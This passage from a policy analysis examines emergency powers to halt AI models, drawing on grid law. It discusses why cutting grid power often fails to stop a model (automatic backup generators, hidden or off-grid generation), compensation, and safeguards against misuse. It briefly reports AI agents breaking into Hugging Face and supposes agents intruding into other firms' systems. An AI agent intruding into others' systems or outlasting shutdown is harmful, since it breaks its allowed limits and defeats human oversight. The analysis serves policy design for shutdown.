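Suppose PJM had used its authority on a data centre that draws 100 megawatts. The site would have switched from the grid to its generators, leaving 100 megawatts for everyone else, and its chips would have kept working as before. This is a good result for a grid operator, and Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Hoplamazian that the orders were "probably a win-win". But it would not have stopped a model running at the site. That would require the generators to be off as well, and the orders required them to run.

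In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that, according to the state environmental agency, the data centres that the substation served ran on backup power for several days.

Many data centres switch to backup power automatically when they detect a disturbance on the grid, according to a press report on MishTalk, so nobody at the site has to decide to start the generators. If a utility opened the breaker to stop an AI system at one of these sites, the backup equipment would respond as it does to an ordinary power failure and keep the system running.

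A site with enough diesel to run its generators for two days at full load could run for about four days at half load, and for longer if fuel deliveries continued. To stop the machines before the fuel ran out, officials would need authority over the generators as well as the grid connection.

Authorities would also need to know about all the generators. In September 2026, New Jersey fined the operator of a data centre that powers Microsoft's Copilot $1 million after a drone revealed 62 secretly installed gas generators (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center powering Microsoft Copilot with $1m fine*). If the state had relied on official records to cut off the building's power, it would have missed these generators, which could have kept the building running.

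Some new data centres use on-site generation as more than a backup. Caterpillar is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators for a data centre campus in Utah, more than the entire demand of Austin, Texas, according to *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026). Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of gas turbines power the expansion of that site. A utility cannot cut power to a data centre that has no grid connection.

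A commentary in RTO Insider presents off-grid power as an advantage for the industry because it brings "freedom from political meddling", and warns data centre companies that a future president might want to cut off their electricity. The DATA Act, a bill from Senator Tom Cotton, would also exempt large users on a separate electric grid from FERC regulation. Grid disconnection may therefore be least useful at some of the largest AI data centres.

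### The other tenants

A mid-sized AI company may rent space in a colocation data centre, a building where many businesses keep their machines. The utility typically supplies the whole building, and the building's operator divides the power among the tenants. If the building draws 40 megawatts and the AI company's racks use 2, then 95 per cent of the load the utility would disconnect by cutting the supply belongs to other tenants.

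Cutting grid power to a shared data center affects neither the AI company nor the other tenants as long as the backup generators work. If officials manage to stop the generators too, the AI system shuts down along with all the other tenants' systems.

Whether that damage is worth accepting depends on how likely the blackout is to stop the agent. If the agent would otherwise do another $200 million of harm, and a blackout would cost the other tenants $30 million, the blackout needs more than a 15 per cent chance of preventing that harm to be worthwhile. At a site with good generators, cutting the grid connection alone would probably have a lower chance than that. The tenants' losses are also hard to estimate in advance, since one of them may be running software for a hospital.

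The building's operator could do much better by switching off only the 2 megawatts. It knows which racks each customer rents and can usually cut power to those racks alone, whether the electricity comes from the grid or a generator. An order to the operator would leave the other 38 megawatts running and avoid the backup problem. This is the facility-level step in the Brown paper. In a shared building, it is hard to see why officials would prefer to go through the utility unless the operator refused or could not be reached.

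The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that disruption at AI data centres can spread to other essential systems, and that demand for computing already exceeds supply. Businesses that lost their machines might therefore struggle to rent replacements. The report proposes designating AI data centres as a critical infrastructure sector. This would make sense as protection against attacks and blackouts, but it could complicate an emergency stop. The January orders exempted generators that served critical needs, and owners of data centres with critical status could ask for similar exemptions from an order to stop an AI system.

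### Proposals for wider powers

Most proposals to widen curtailment powers are still about electricity shortages. PJM's August plan includes a registry that lists where large users are and whether they have brought their own power supply. This would help officials find big data centres, and it might have prevented PJM's uncertainty in January, but it would not show which models were running there or which tenant had rented the chips.

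Other proposals would set conditions before a data centre connects, as Texas does. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities add a binding clause when they approve a data centre's energy supply. The city would keep the right to reduce or temporarily shut off that supply in a citywide emergency such as a heatwave, although it might need the agreement of utilities or state regulators. The institute also praises a proposal from a bipartisan group of state legislators to give new data centres in PJM's territory only interruptible service. Technology companies have resisted the proposal.

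A city could write such a clause more broadly, so that the developer also agreed to disconnection when the computing itself was dangerous. That would solve much of the purpose problem, because the developer would have little ground to object to a disconnection it had agreed to in the contract. But city officials would need someone to tell them when an AI system was dangerous, and a clause about supply from the grid would still leave the generators running.

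The AI Kill Switch Act relies on a company's own technical processes rather than on cutting electricity, according to DW. This is more precise than a power cut, but it works only if the bill covers the company and the company controls the machines. OpenAI is voluntarily working on the same kind of measure. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios.

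Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The proposed British amendment is a partial exception, because it covers data centres directly and includes drills. A drill at a shared data centre could test whether the generators start automatically and whether the staff on duty can find the right racks. To pass, the operator should have to cut all power to one tenant's machines while the neighbouring racks keep running.

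## Who bears the cost

An emergency order costs money even when it works. A power plant told to start up burns fuel its owner had not planned to buy, a factory told to shut down loses production, and a developer told to halt a model loses sales. Grid law sets in advance how much compensation power plants and factories receive, from nothing to several times their loss. The AI Kill Switch Act has no compensation clause, so a developer seeking payment would have to rely on the US Constitution, which offers little for a temporary halt.

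### What Australia pays a directed plant

When AEMO directs a power plant to run, it pays the owner by formula:

payment = energy supplied × 90th-percentile price

The price in the formula is the level that the region's spot price, the market price at any given moment, exceeded only 10 per cent of the time over the past 12 months. According to AEMO's *Participant Guide to Compensation Claims in the NEM* (2022), the owner gets this payment instead of the spot price and does not have to claim it. An owner whose costs were higher can then claim the difference:

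further claim = net direct costs − payment already received

Direct costs include fuel, starting the plant, and extra maintenance and staff. They generally exclude fixed costs the owner would have paid anyway. The owner can also claim for revenue lost because of the direction.

Suppose AEMO directs a gas plant to run at 100 megawatts for four hours when the 90th-percentile price is A$180 per megawatt-hour. The plant supplies 400 megawatt-hours, so AEMO pays A$72,000. If running the plant cost A$90,000, the owner can claim another A$18,000.

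An independent expert must assess claims of A$20,000 or more, and smaller ones if the claims together reach A$100,000. AEMO might therefore decide this claim itself. For larger claims, the expert reviews invoices and contracts, questions the owner and lets it comment on a draft before settling the amount.

Most directed plants claim compensation beyond the automatic payment. AEMO's *Rule change proposal to align the compensation frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that this payment has historically fallen short of their costs. Every extra claim takes the owner time to prepare and costs AEMO money to assess.

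The payments can also change how owners behave before an emergency. In June 2022 a cap on wholesale prices was too low for many Australian plants to cover their costs. They withdrew from the market, and AEMO had to direct plants to run and eventually suspend the market. JEC's *Submission to AEMC Review into electricity compensation frameworks draft report* (2024), from a consumer advocacy group, describes owners withdrawing supply to be directed, because they preferred the compensation to ordinary market revenue. Owners losing money at the capped price had an obvious reason to wait for an order that covered their costs, but waiting made the shortage worse.

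### The Torrens Island battery and the 2026 draft rule

The Australian formula can also pay far too much. AGL's 250-megawatt battery at Torrens Island in South Australia makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling it later. In November 2025 AEMO directed the battery on three days because very low demand threatened the grid's security, and the directions kept it from charging in the cheapest hour.

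Energy-Storage.news' *AGL's Torrens Island BESS in South Australia hit by a second AEMO* puts the battery's resulting losses at A$5,354 and A$3,876 on consecutive days. The formula suggested compensation of up to A$37,895 and A$28,091, about seven times as much. A battery that misses the cheapest hour loses only the difference between that hour's price and the price it pays later. The formula instead uses the 90th-percentile price, which has little to do with that difference, because the rule's designers had ordinary power plants in mind.

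In July 2026 the AEMC, which makes the market's rules, published a draft replacement. AEMC's *Improving Compensation Frameworks* (2026) would base the automatic payment on a volume-weighted average price:

average price = total market revenue ÷ total energy sold

AEMO would calculate this average price over the past 12 months for each technology in each region, with separate figures for battery charging and discharging. It would leave out periods when the authorities had intervened in the market. If gas plants in a region had sold 1,000 megawatt-hours at A$100 and 500 at A$220, their average price would be A$140. The plant in the earlier example would then get A$56,000 automatically and could claim A$34,000 more.

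AEMO had wanted to add a fixed sum to the payment, because following a direction can cost more than normal running. The AEMC refused. Owners who are underpaid can make a further claim, but consumers have no way to recover overpayments. Some battery companies objected to using an average and wanted payments based on how they had planned to use their batteries. The draft keeps the average but lets owners claim opportunity costs, such as the profit they lose when they have to sell a battery's stored energy too early. The new price would apply from October 2028.

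### Europe's minimum payment

In the European Union, system operators can change a plant's or customer's schedule to relieve a problem on the network, which European law calls redispatching. They are supposed to buy these changes in a market where they can. When they order them instead, Article 13(7) of the EU's 2019 Electricity Regulation sets a floor for compensation:

payment ≥ the higher of C and R

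Here C is the extra operating cost that the order causes. R is the net revenue the owner would otherwise have earned on the day-ahead market, including any subsidy tied to output. The operator pays a combination of C and R if paying only the higher of the two would make the compensation unjustifiably low or high.

For example, a grid operator orders a wind farm to cut its output by 50 megawatts for four hours. The farm would have sold those 200 megawatt-hours at €70 each and received a subsidy of €20 each. It saves no fuel by stopping, so it loses €18,000 in net revenue, and its added operating costs are close to zero. The operator owes it at least €18,000. A gas plant that had planned to stay idle but is ordered to start up loses no revenue, so the operator owes it at least the cost of the extra fuel.

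The floor does not protect a producer that accepted a connection agreement without guaranteed firm delivery. The producer may have accepted those terms in exchange for a cheaper or earlier connection, so paying it for each cut would compensate it twice. The Texas utility commission used similar reasoning when it required the Crusoe data centre to be able to shut down quickly, without payment for that ability, as a condition of connection.

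An order to halt an AI model is more like the order to the wind farm than an Australian direction to a gas plant, because the developer spends little on complying but loses revenue. The developer would receive almost nothing under a law that copied the Australian list of direct costs, but could be owed a great deal under one that copied the European floor.

### Paid in advance, or not at all

Interruptible customers are easier to compensate because they name their price before anything goes wrong. A typical contract pays for being available:

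payment = megawatts on call × hours on call × price per megawatt per hour

A steelworks that agrees to be available to cut its demand by 20 megawatts during 2,000 hours, at $8 per megawatt per hour, collects $320,000 even if the operator never calls on it. If each megawatt-hour it gives up costs it $1,000 in lost production, ten hours of cuts cost it $200,000 and leave it $120,000 ahead. It loses money only if the cuts exceed 16 hours. Nobody has to assess its losses afterwards. Companies that lose less by stopping also tend to offer lower prices, so the operator ends up cutting power to the companies it harms least.

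Ordinary customers cut off in load shedding usually get no compensation beyond not being charged for the electricity they did not use, partly because the losses are so large. Utilities in Texas had cut 20,000 megawatts by the evening of 15 February 2021. If customers valued each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000, full compensation would have cost $200 million an hour. An operator who had to pay that much might hesitate to cut anyone, and a delay of a few minutes could black out the whole state.

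Customers also have difficulty winning damages in court. Utilities' terms of service commonly exclude liability for outages caused by ordinary negligence. In 1999, the Texas Supreme Court upheld such a limit on liability for economic losses in a case the supermarket chain Auchan brought against Houston's electricity company.

In June 2023 the same court gave ERCOT much broader protection, ruling 5–4 in *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* that the grid operator shares the state's sovereign immunity. This immunity prevents people from suing a government for damages without its consent. ERCOT is a private non-profit corporation, but the majority reasoned that it performs a governmental function under the state utility commission's complete control. The majority also held that complaints like these belonged with the commission. The four dissenting justices would not have extended sovereign immunity to a private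 body.

In the two disputes the court decided, San Antonio's city-owned utility challenged ERCOT's handling of unpaid market bills after the storm, and a power company accused ERCOT of using misleading forecasts to lure it into building plants. But the ruling also blocks damages claims from people who lost power, so they had to pursue other companies. A Texas appeals court held in December 2023 that the companies that generate power owed retail customers no duty to keep supplying them. In June 2025 the state Supreme Court dismissed nuisance claims against the companies that own the wires, though it let the customers try again to make a case for gross negligence.

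Immunity from liability lets an operator act quickly without fearing bankruptcy, but it also removes one reason to be careful. In 2021, Texas utilities cut power to gas facilities that supplied power plants. Much of the cost of that mistake fell on customers, who had no say in preparing the lists of facilities to be spared from blackouts.

### The bill for keeping Campbell open

Section 202(c) first leaves the companies involved to agree on payment. If they cannot, FERC can set terms it considers just and reasonable, including who pays whom. Two weeks after the Energy Secretary's first order on the Campbell coal plant in Michigan, in May 2025, Consumers Energy asked FERC to require MISO, the regional grid operator, to create a way to recover the cost. In August FERC agreed to spread the cost across the northern and central parts of MISO's territory in proportion to electricity demand. Utility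 Dive reports that FERC rejected calls to confine the cost to Michigan or to charge MISO's southern region as well.

The company then had to ask FERC to approve a specific amount:

recoverable cost = cost of keeping the plant available − market revenue

In January 2026, Consumers Energy's *Cost Recovery Filing Pursuant to Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* set out the calculation for the first order, which lasted 90 days.

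| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Fuel | 55.253 |
| Operations and maintenance | 11.490 |
| Depreciation | 31.467 |
| Return on the owners' investment | 20.670 |
| Property taxes, insurance and fees | 0.559 |
| Legal and other costs | 0.214 |
| Total cost | 119.653 |
| Market revenue | −77.672 |
| Net cost | 41.981 |

Depreciation and the return on investment come to $52.1 million, which is more than the net cost, so without them the plant would have earned about $10 million more than it spent. Both mostly concern money that the owners had put into the plant years earlier. Under a 2022 settlement in Michigan, Consumers Energy could recover the plant's remaining book value even after closing it, so its customers would have paid much of this anyway. Under the Australian approach, which generally excludes recurring fixed costs, the company might have had no further claim. An argument for including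 these items is that customers in other states were now benefiting from a plant that Michigan's customers would otherwise have paid off alone.

Estimates of the total cost of the Campbell orders differ widely, partly because they cover different periods. Utility Dive took its figure for the first 38 days from the company's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Michigan Public's *Cost to keep Michigan coal power plant running under Trump administration orders* (2025) gives a figure through September 2025. The highest estimate comes from Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), which also cites SEC filings. Earthjustice represented environmental groups in the lawsuit against the orders.

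| Period | Reported cost | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 38 days | $29 million | $763,000 |
| First order (90 days) | $42 million, net | $466,000 |
| To 30 September 2025 | $80 million | about $611,000 |
| To June 2026 | over $248 million | $642,000 |

Earthjustice does not say whether its figure is net of market revenue, but it probably is. The plant's total costs under the first order were $1.33 million a day, about twice Earthjustice's rate. *DOE Reups Campbell Coal Plant Emergency Ops; Losses Top $135M* (Cook, 2026) also describes the sum in February as a loss.

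The lowest estimate is from a lawyer for Consumers Energy, who told the D.C. Circuit in May 2026 that the net cost so far was $43 million (Lavelle, *Trump admin defends its coal must-run orders in court*). That figure probably leaves out the later orders, because it is so close to the figure for the first order alone.

The lawyer was in court mainly to argue that no ruling should undermine the company's ability to recover its costs. The judges later struck down the first order, but the company had already burned the coal. If owners expected to lose their compensation whenever a court found an order unlawful, they would have good reason to sue before complying. A payment rule for AI should therefore cover companies that obey an order in good faith, even if a court later cancels it.

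Electricity customers across much of the Midwest are to pay for the Energy Department's orders. This compensation protects the plant's owners but gives the Energy Secretary no financial reason to refrain from issuing such orders.

### What the US Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A developer whose model had been halted could sue for payment under this clause even if the AI Kill Switch Act did not provide for compensation. Three Supreme Court decisions suggest that the developer would usually lose.

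In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Virginia order that landowners cut down red cedars carrying a fungus that damaged nearby apple orchards. The owners could keep the timber, but the state did not pay for the value of the standing trees. The Court reasoned that when the state had to choose between two kinds of property, it could sacrifice the cedars to save an apple industry worth far more to the public. The case shows that owners who did nothing wrong may still not be compensated when their property endangers others.

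As Japanese forces approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army destroyed oil terminals there to keep them out of enemy hands. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed but refused to pay for the terminals, and the Supreme Court upheld that refusal by seven votes to two in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). An official who destroyed a model's weights to stop hostile agents from using them could cite this case against paying compensation, but it concerned military necessity in wartime, and a court might not extend it to a peacetime cyberattack.

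*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the case closest to a temporary halt. A planning agency stopped nearly all building on certain land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. The owners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land for that time. The Court disagreed, by six votes to three, because land that an owner cannot build on for a while keeps most of its value. Judges must instead weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The Court added that a freeze of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

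On that reasoning, a halt of a few days or weeks would rarely entitle the developer to compensation, because it would keep its weights and chips and could earn money from them again. Once Congress had passed a law on emergency stops, a developer could also hardly claim that a stop was unexpected. Courts mostly rejected similar claims from businesses that governments closed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

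Longer halts are less certain because AI models lose their value much faster than land does. A rough measure of the harm is:

share of value lost = length of halt ÷ useful life

Land lasts indefinitely, so a 32-month halt takes up a small share of its life. But if a developer expects a new model to sell well for 12 months before a better one replaces it, a six-month halt destroys about half the model's value. No court appears to have decided such a case. A judge could answer that the developer still owns the research, data and chips that will produce its next model.

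The government would also have a weaker defence against a compensation claim if it took over a system instead of stopping it. It seized a coal mine during the Second World War to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it compensate the owner for operating losses. If officials seized a data centre and ran a developer's model for their own purposes, the developer could make a similar claim.

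A developer that thinks an order is unlawful would normally ask a court to cancel it. A ruling in its favor could return the model to service, but the general statute for challenging federal agencies does not provide damages for sales lost in the meantime.

### Should a halted developer be paid?

The Constitution sets only a minimum for compensation, and Congress could choose to pay more, for instance to make officials think harder before they act. Export law did not require the Commerce Department to compensate Anthropic for the nearly three weeks in June 2026 when nobody could buy access to Fable 5. An official who had to justify the expense might have first checked whether other models could write the same exploit.

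This only works if the official's own agency pays. The Treasury pays most court judgments against the federal government from a standing fund, so even a successful claim would leave the agency's budget untouched. Charging the agency directly, however, would risk deterring worthwhile orders. An order that would cost companies $160 million and has a one in ten chance of preventing $5 billion of damage is worth giving, because its expected benefit is $500 million. But CISA's 2024 budget was just under $3 billion, and its director might well be reluctant to spend more than 5 per cent of such a budget on a danger that would probably never materialise.

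Compensation would also make companies more willing to comply. A developer that loses $30 million a day by obeying an order would save money by defying it and paying the House bill's top fine of $20 million a day. If the government covered half the loss, obeying would cost $15 million a day, less than the fine. A company that expects compensation also has less reason to spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about what the order covers.

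The first argument against compensation is that the company receiving the order may have caused the danger. A plant owner that AEMO directs has usually not caused the shortage, whereas the House bill aims its emergency orders at the company whose system was involved in the incident. Few people would think a restaurant owner should be compensated for lost takings when health inspectors close the restaurant for poisoning its customers.

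Full compensation would also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. Suppose a developer would lose $140 million in a ten-day halt, and better monitoring costing $30 million a year would cut the yearly chance of such a halt from 40 to 10 per cent. The monitoring would save an average of $42 million a year, so it would be worth buying. If the government reimbursed the whole loss, the developer would save nothing by avoiding a halt and would need some other reason to spend the $30 million. A developer with an unpopular model might welcome an order to halt, as the owners of some Australian power plants preferred to be directed to run in 2022.

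Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different companies. A company whose poor precautions caused an incident should not profit from it, but other companies may lose just as much without having done anything wrong.

### Testing a split rule

A law could pay each company according to its share of the fault:

payment = (1 − f) × L

Here f is the company's share of the fault, from 0 to 1. L is its lost revenue, minus what it saved by not running the model, plus the cost of carrying out the order.

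In a hypothetical case, Developer A's agents break into other companies' computers because A ignored warnings about its monitoring. Officials halt A's model for ten days, which costs A $14 million a day. A cloud company, B, sells the same model to its own clients and loses $1 million a day. Officials also tell a rival, Developer C, to slow a similar model by 40 per cent for three days while they check it for the same flaw, and they find nothing. C normally makes $10 million a day, so it loses $12 million. The House bill would not authorise the order to C, but a broader law might.

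| Company | Fault | Loss | Payment if everyone is compensated | Payment under the split rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1 | $140 million | $140 million | 0 |
| Cloud company B | 0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer C | 0 | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Total | | $162 million | $162 million | $22 million |

The split rule costs the government less than a seventh as much as paying everyone, and A still has a reason to buy better monitoring. The government could also recover the $22 million from A, so that taxpayers would pay nothing.

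The figure for C is probably too high, though, because many of A's customers would switch to C during the halt. If they brought C an extra $8 million of profit over the remaining seven days, C would have lost only $4 million overall. An assessor who ignored this extra profit could badly overpay C, much as the Australian formula could overpay the Torrens Island battery. The assessor would need to examine C's accounts, as the Australian experts examine a plant's fuel contracts.

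Compensation is much harder to settle when fault is unclear. If a hacker got past good defences, f is zero and A is owed $140 million. If A was half to blame, it is owed $70 million. With so much money depending on f, A would fight over it for months and might be tempted to hide records that made it look careless. The law could reduce that temptation by presuming fault whenever a company fails to preserve its records. The House bill already requires companies to preserve them after an emergency order.

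It would also need to define fault. If Anthropic is right that no model can be fully resistant to jailbreaks, a jailbreak alone cannot prove carelessness. A fairer test would be whether the company took the precautions a competent developer would have taken and acted promptly once it learned of the problem.

Bystanders should not have to wait for that dispute to end. The government could pay B and C within weeks, as AEMO pays directed plants, and postpone A's claim until investigators finish.

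### Customers who depend on the model

The largest losses may fall on businesses that use the model but don't supply it. Contracts for online services commonly limit a supplier's liability to the fees paid and excuse the supplier for stopping on a government's orders. An insurance firm that pays $50,000 a month to have a model sort its claims might get back about $17,000 for a ten-day halt, but could lose $400,000 if it had to hire temporary staff and pay penalties for late claims.

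Paying all such customers in full would be impractical, because a popular model may have millions of users and officials could not check how much each had lost. Full compensation would also discourage customers from protecting themselves. A firm that can switch to another developer's model within an hour loses very little, and it has more reason to arrange this if nobody will reimburse its losses.

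A developer should at least refund customers for the days when the service was unavailable. Hospitals and emergency services also need a working substitute, which would be more useful to them than money that arrives weeks later. The government could pay another developer in advance to provide a backup service, much as a grid operator pays a steelworks to be ready to cut its power use.

Developers could also offer customers a choice between firm and interruptible service. Businesses that could wait out a halt would pay less, while others would pay extra for guaranteed access to a different model. For example, an insurance firm that would lose $400,000 in a ten-day halt might be offered the guarantee for another $3,000 a month. If it expected such a halt about once in ten years, the guarantee would cost $36,000 a year and save an average of $40,000 a year, so it would be just worth buying.

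Customers may also try to sue the developer. An AI law would need to protect companies that obey an order, as Australian law does for directions, but only against claims for losses caused by obeying it. If Developer A's agents had corrupted the insurance firm's records before the halt, the firm should still be able to sue A for that damage.

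## Safeguards against misuse of emergency powers

An official who can halt a company's product at short notice could use that power to punish a critic, help a rival or get around a law that Congress will not change. Having to pay compensation might deter some of this, but grid law relies more on rules about who can give orders, what officials must try first, whom they may single out and how long an order lasts. The AI Kill Switch Act contains only some of these safeguards.

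### Last resort and equal treatment

A grid operator's independence from power companies keeps profit from influencing its emergency decisions. FERC reinforces this independence by barring employees of the regional operators it regulates from holding a financial interest in companies that trade in the market. But the operator's independence doesn't prevent an energy secretary from giving the order instead.

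The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/941* (2019) restricts the orders governments may give during serious electricity shortages, whether present or imminent. Governments may compel companies or customers to act only when market options have run out or are evidently not enough. They may disconnect customers by force only after exhausting voluntary disconnection. Without these limits, a ministry might often prefer force, because ordering a steelworks to stop is cheaper for the ministry than paying it to stop. But the ministry itself decides during the crisis whether market options are evidently not enough, and nobody can prove afterwards what the market would have offered if the ministry had waited another hour.

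Compulsory measures must also be "necessary, proportionate, non-discriminatory and temporary" and must not unduly distort competition. A government may not, for example, cut off a foreign-owned factory merely to spare a domestic one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/943* similarly requires operators to address everyday network congestion with non-discriminatory, market-based solutions.

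Each country must write a plan before any crisis, which makes discrimination easier to detect. The European Union template requires the plan to specify the categories of users with special protection against disconnection and to justify that protection. A minister who spared a friend's factory outside those categories would have to explain the exception. Governments are expected to publish the plans, without sensitive details, and to test them in a simulation every two years.

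An equal-treatment rule would have made the June directive harder to defend. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Before officials restrict an American hosted model, Maldonado wants them to show that the dangerous capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. That may be too strict, since the government could then never act against a danger that several models share. A milder rule would let officials start with one model but require them to explain in writing why they had not restricted the others.

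### Time limits and renewals

A time limit forces somebody to look at the evidence again before an emergency order can continue. The 90-day limit on some section 202(c) orders is weak because the official who issued the order can also renew it. By November 2026, seven consecutive temporary orders had kept the Campbell plant open for almost 18 months. The European regulation requires measures to be temporary but doesn't set a maximum duration.

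American presidents have used renewals in the same way for much longer. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a notice. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. A time limit on each order therefore achieves little unless the order is harder to renew than to issue.

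### Reports after an intervention

Under the European Union regulation, the authority that declared an electricity crisis must report on it within three months of its end. The report must justify any compulsory measures and assess whether they were proportionate and effective. It must also compare how much demand customers gave up voluntarily with how much the authorities cut by force, which would embarrass a government that had hardly tried voluntary reductions.

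However, the authority assesses its own conduct. The Commission and a group of national officials can ask for more information, but the group can only make recommendations. The deadline for the report also runs from the end of the crisis, so a government could delay the report indefinitely by continuing to declare that the crisis isn't over.

In Australia, AEMO must publish a report as soon as practicable each time it directs a plant, explaining why the direction was necessary, how AEMO worked out the latest time to intervene and how the direction changed the market's results. From 2017 it directed gas plants in South Australia hundreds of times, because the state's grid often had too few spinning machines to remain stable. Readers of the reports could see that the cause was a lasting shortage of equipment, although the reports did not stop the directions. In 2021 the network owner installed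 four large machines to steady the grid, which reduced the need for directions.

### Why court review comes late

Under the Federal Power Act, someone who objects to an order has 30 days to ask the agency to reconsider it, and must do so before going to court. If the agency does not act within 30 days of the request, the objector may treat the request as refused and go to court. The order stays in force throughout unless the agency or a court suspends it.

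Judges can correct an agency's reading of the law for future orders, but they often can't undo the order under review. The Campbell ruling struck down an order that had already expired, and the department was still answering objections to its second order in 2026, after that one had expired too.

Short orders are also hard to challenge in court, because the order may expire before a judge rules, and courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide. They make an exception when the same dispute is likely to recur and each order ends too soon for a full hearing. A company whose AI system was stopped once, for a week, might not qualify.

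### Appeals and reports under the House bill

The AI Kill Switch Act sets much shorter deadlines. The U.S. House text gives the company 48 hours to petition the Homeland Security Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition is treated as denied if the Secretary doesn't respond by then. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

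| Safeguard | Grid law | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually an operator with no commercial interest | A cabinet secretary |
| Milder measures first | EU: compulsion only as a last resort | Action must be proportionate to the incident |
| Equal treatment | EU: measures must be non-discriminatory | No rule |
| Time limit | US: 90 days for some orders, renewable | None |
| Reconsideration | US: request within 30 days, answer within 30 | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days |
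| Court review | US: within 60 days of the answer | Within 60 days of the order |
| Report | EU: within three months of the crisis ending | To Congress, with no deadline |

The rule that silence counts as refusal partly protects the company. The D.C. Circuit normally refuses to hear a party whose request for reconsideration is still pending, so a Secretary who never answered could otherwise keep the company out of court. But the rule also means the Secretary never has to respond to the company's evidence. A company that expects a refusal might do better to skip the petition, which the bill makes optional, and go straight to court.

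Only the company that received the order can use this route. In the Campbell case, states and environmental groups challenged the order, while the plant's owner complied and concentrated on recovering its costs. A developer that depends on government goodwill might also choose not to sue. Its customers could try an ordinary lawsuit, but a court might decide that Congress meant to exclude them.

The 60-day limit on challenges works poorly for an order that has no end date. Suppose the Secretary halts a model on 1 March and the developer finishes repairing it on 15 May. If the Secretary then refuses to lift the order, the deadline for challenging it has already passed. The developer would have to persuade the court that the refusal was a new decision, and the bill does not mention refusals to lift an order.

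The report to Congress must cover the Secretary's determination, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The Secretary does not have to report whether the order worked, what it cost or whether a milder measure would have been enough. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish the report, but its secrecy clause protects only information that companies submit, so the Secretary could publish the order and the reasons for it.

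### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The strongest evidence that officials might misuse a shutdown power comes from a dispute over military contracts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

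The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk (a supplier that might expose the government to spying or sabotage), or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

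Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. She left the government free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*.

In her final ruling in August, Lin held that the measures violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that officials had denied Anthropic the chance to respond beforehand. Her earlier ruling had said only "probably". The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures. It argued there that the company had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could still access its models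 after the military had deployed them. Lin found that the government's conduct did not show a serious fear of sabotage, since it had considered forcing the company to supply Claude and kept negotiating for a contract after the ban.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a different statute. In the majority opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation harmed the company, but he did not think the advocacy had caused the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department acted only when the company refused a contract term. The third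 judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not reach the speech question because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The courts disagree about what triggered the punishment. Katsas's account explains well why the department stopped buying from Anthropic, but it is much less convincing about why contractors were barred from unrelated business with the company. Lin was reviewing that wider ban, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain, so both courts could be partly right.

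The case also suggests that retaliation would be hard to prove after a shutdown order. A developer that publicly criticises the government will often have refused it something too, and officials can cite the refusal as their reason. David Sacks explained the June directive this way, saying Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw. Hegseth had publicly celebrated the directive, and Rozenshtein thought that, on Anthropic's account, it looked at best like an overreaction and at worst like part of a vindictive campaign.

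### Whether a halt restricts speech

A shutdown order could face a free speech objection even if the official who issued it had no grudge. If the law protects what a model writes, or a user's right to read it, the order could be a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech in advance. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. They have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against a chatbot company, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it is.

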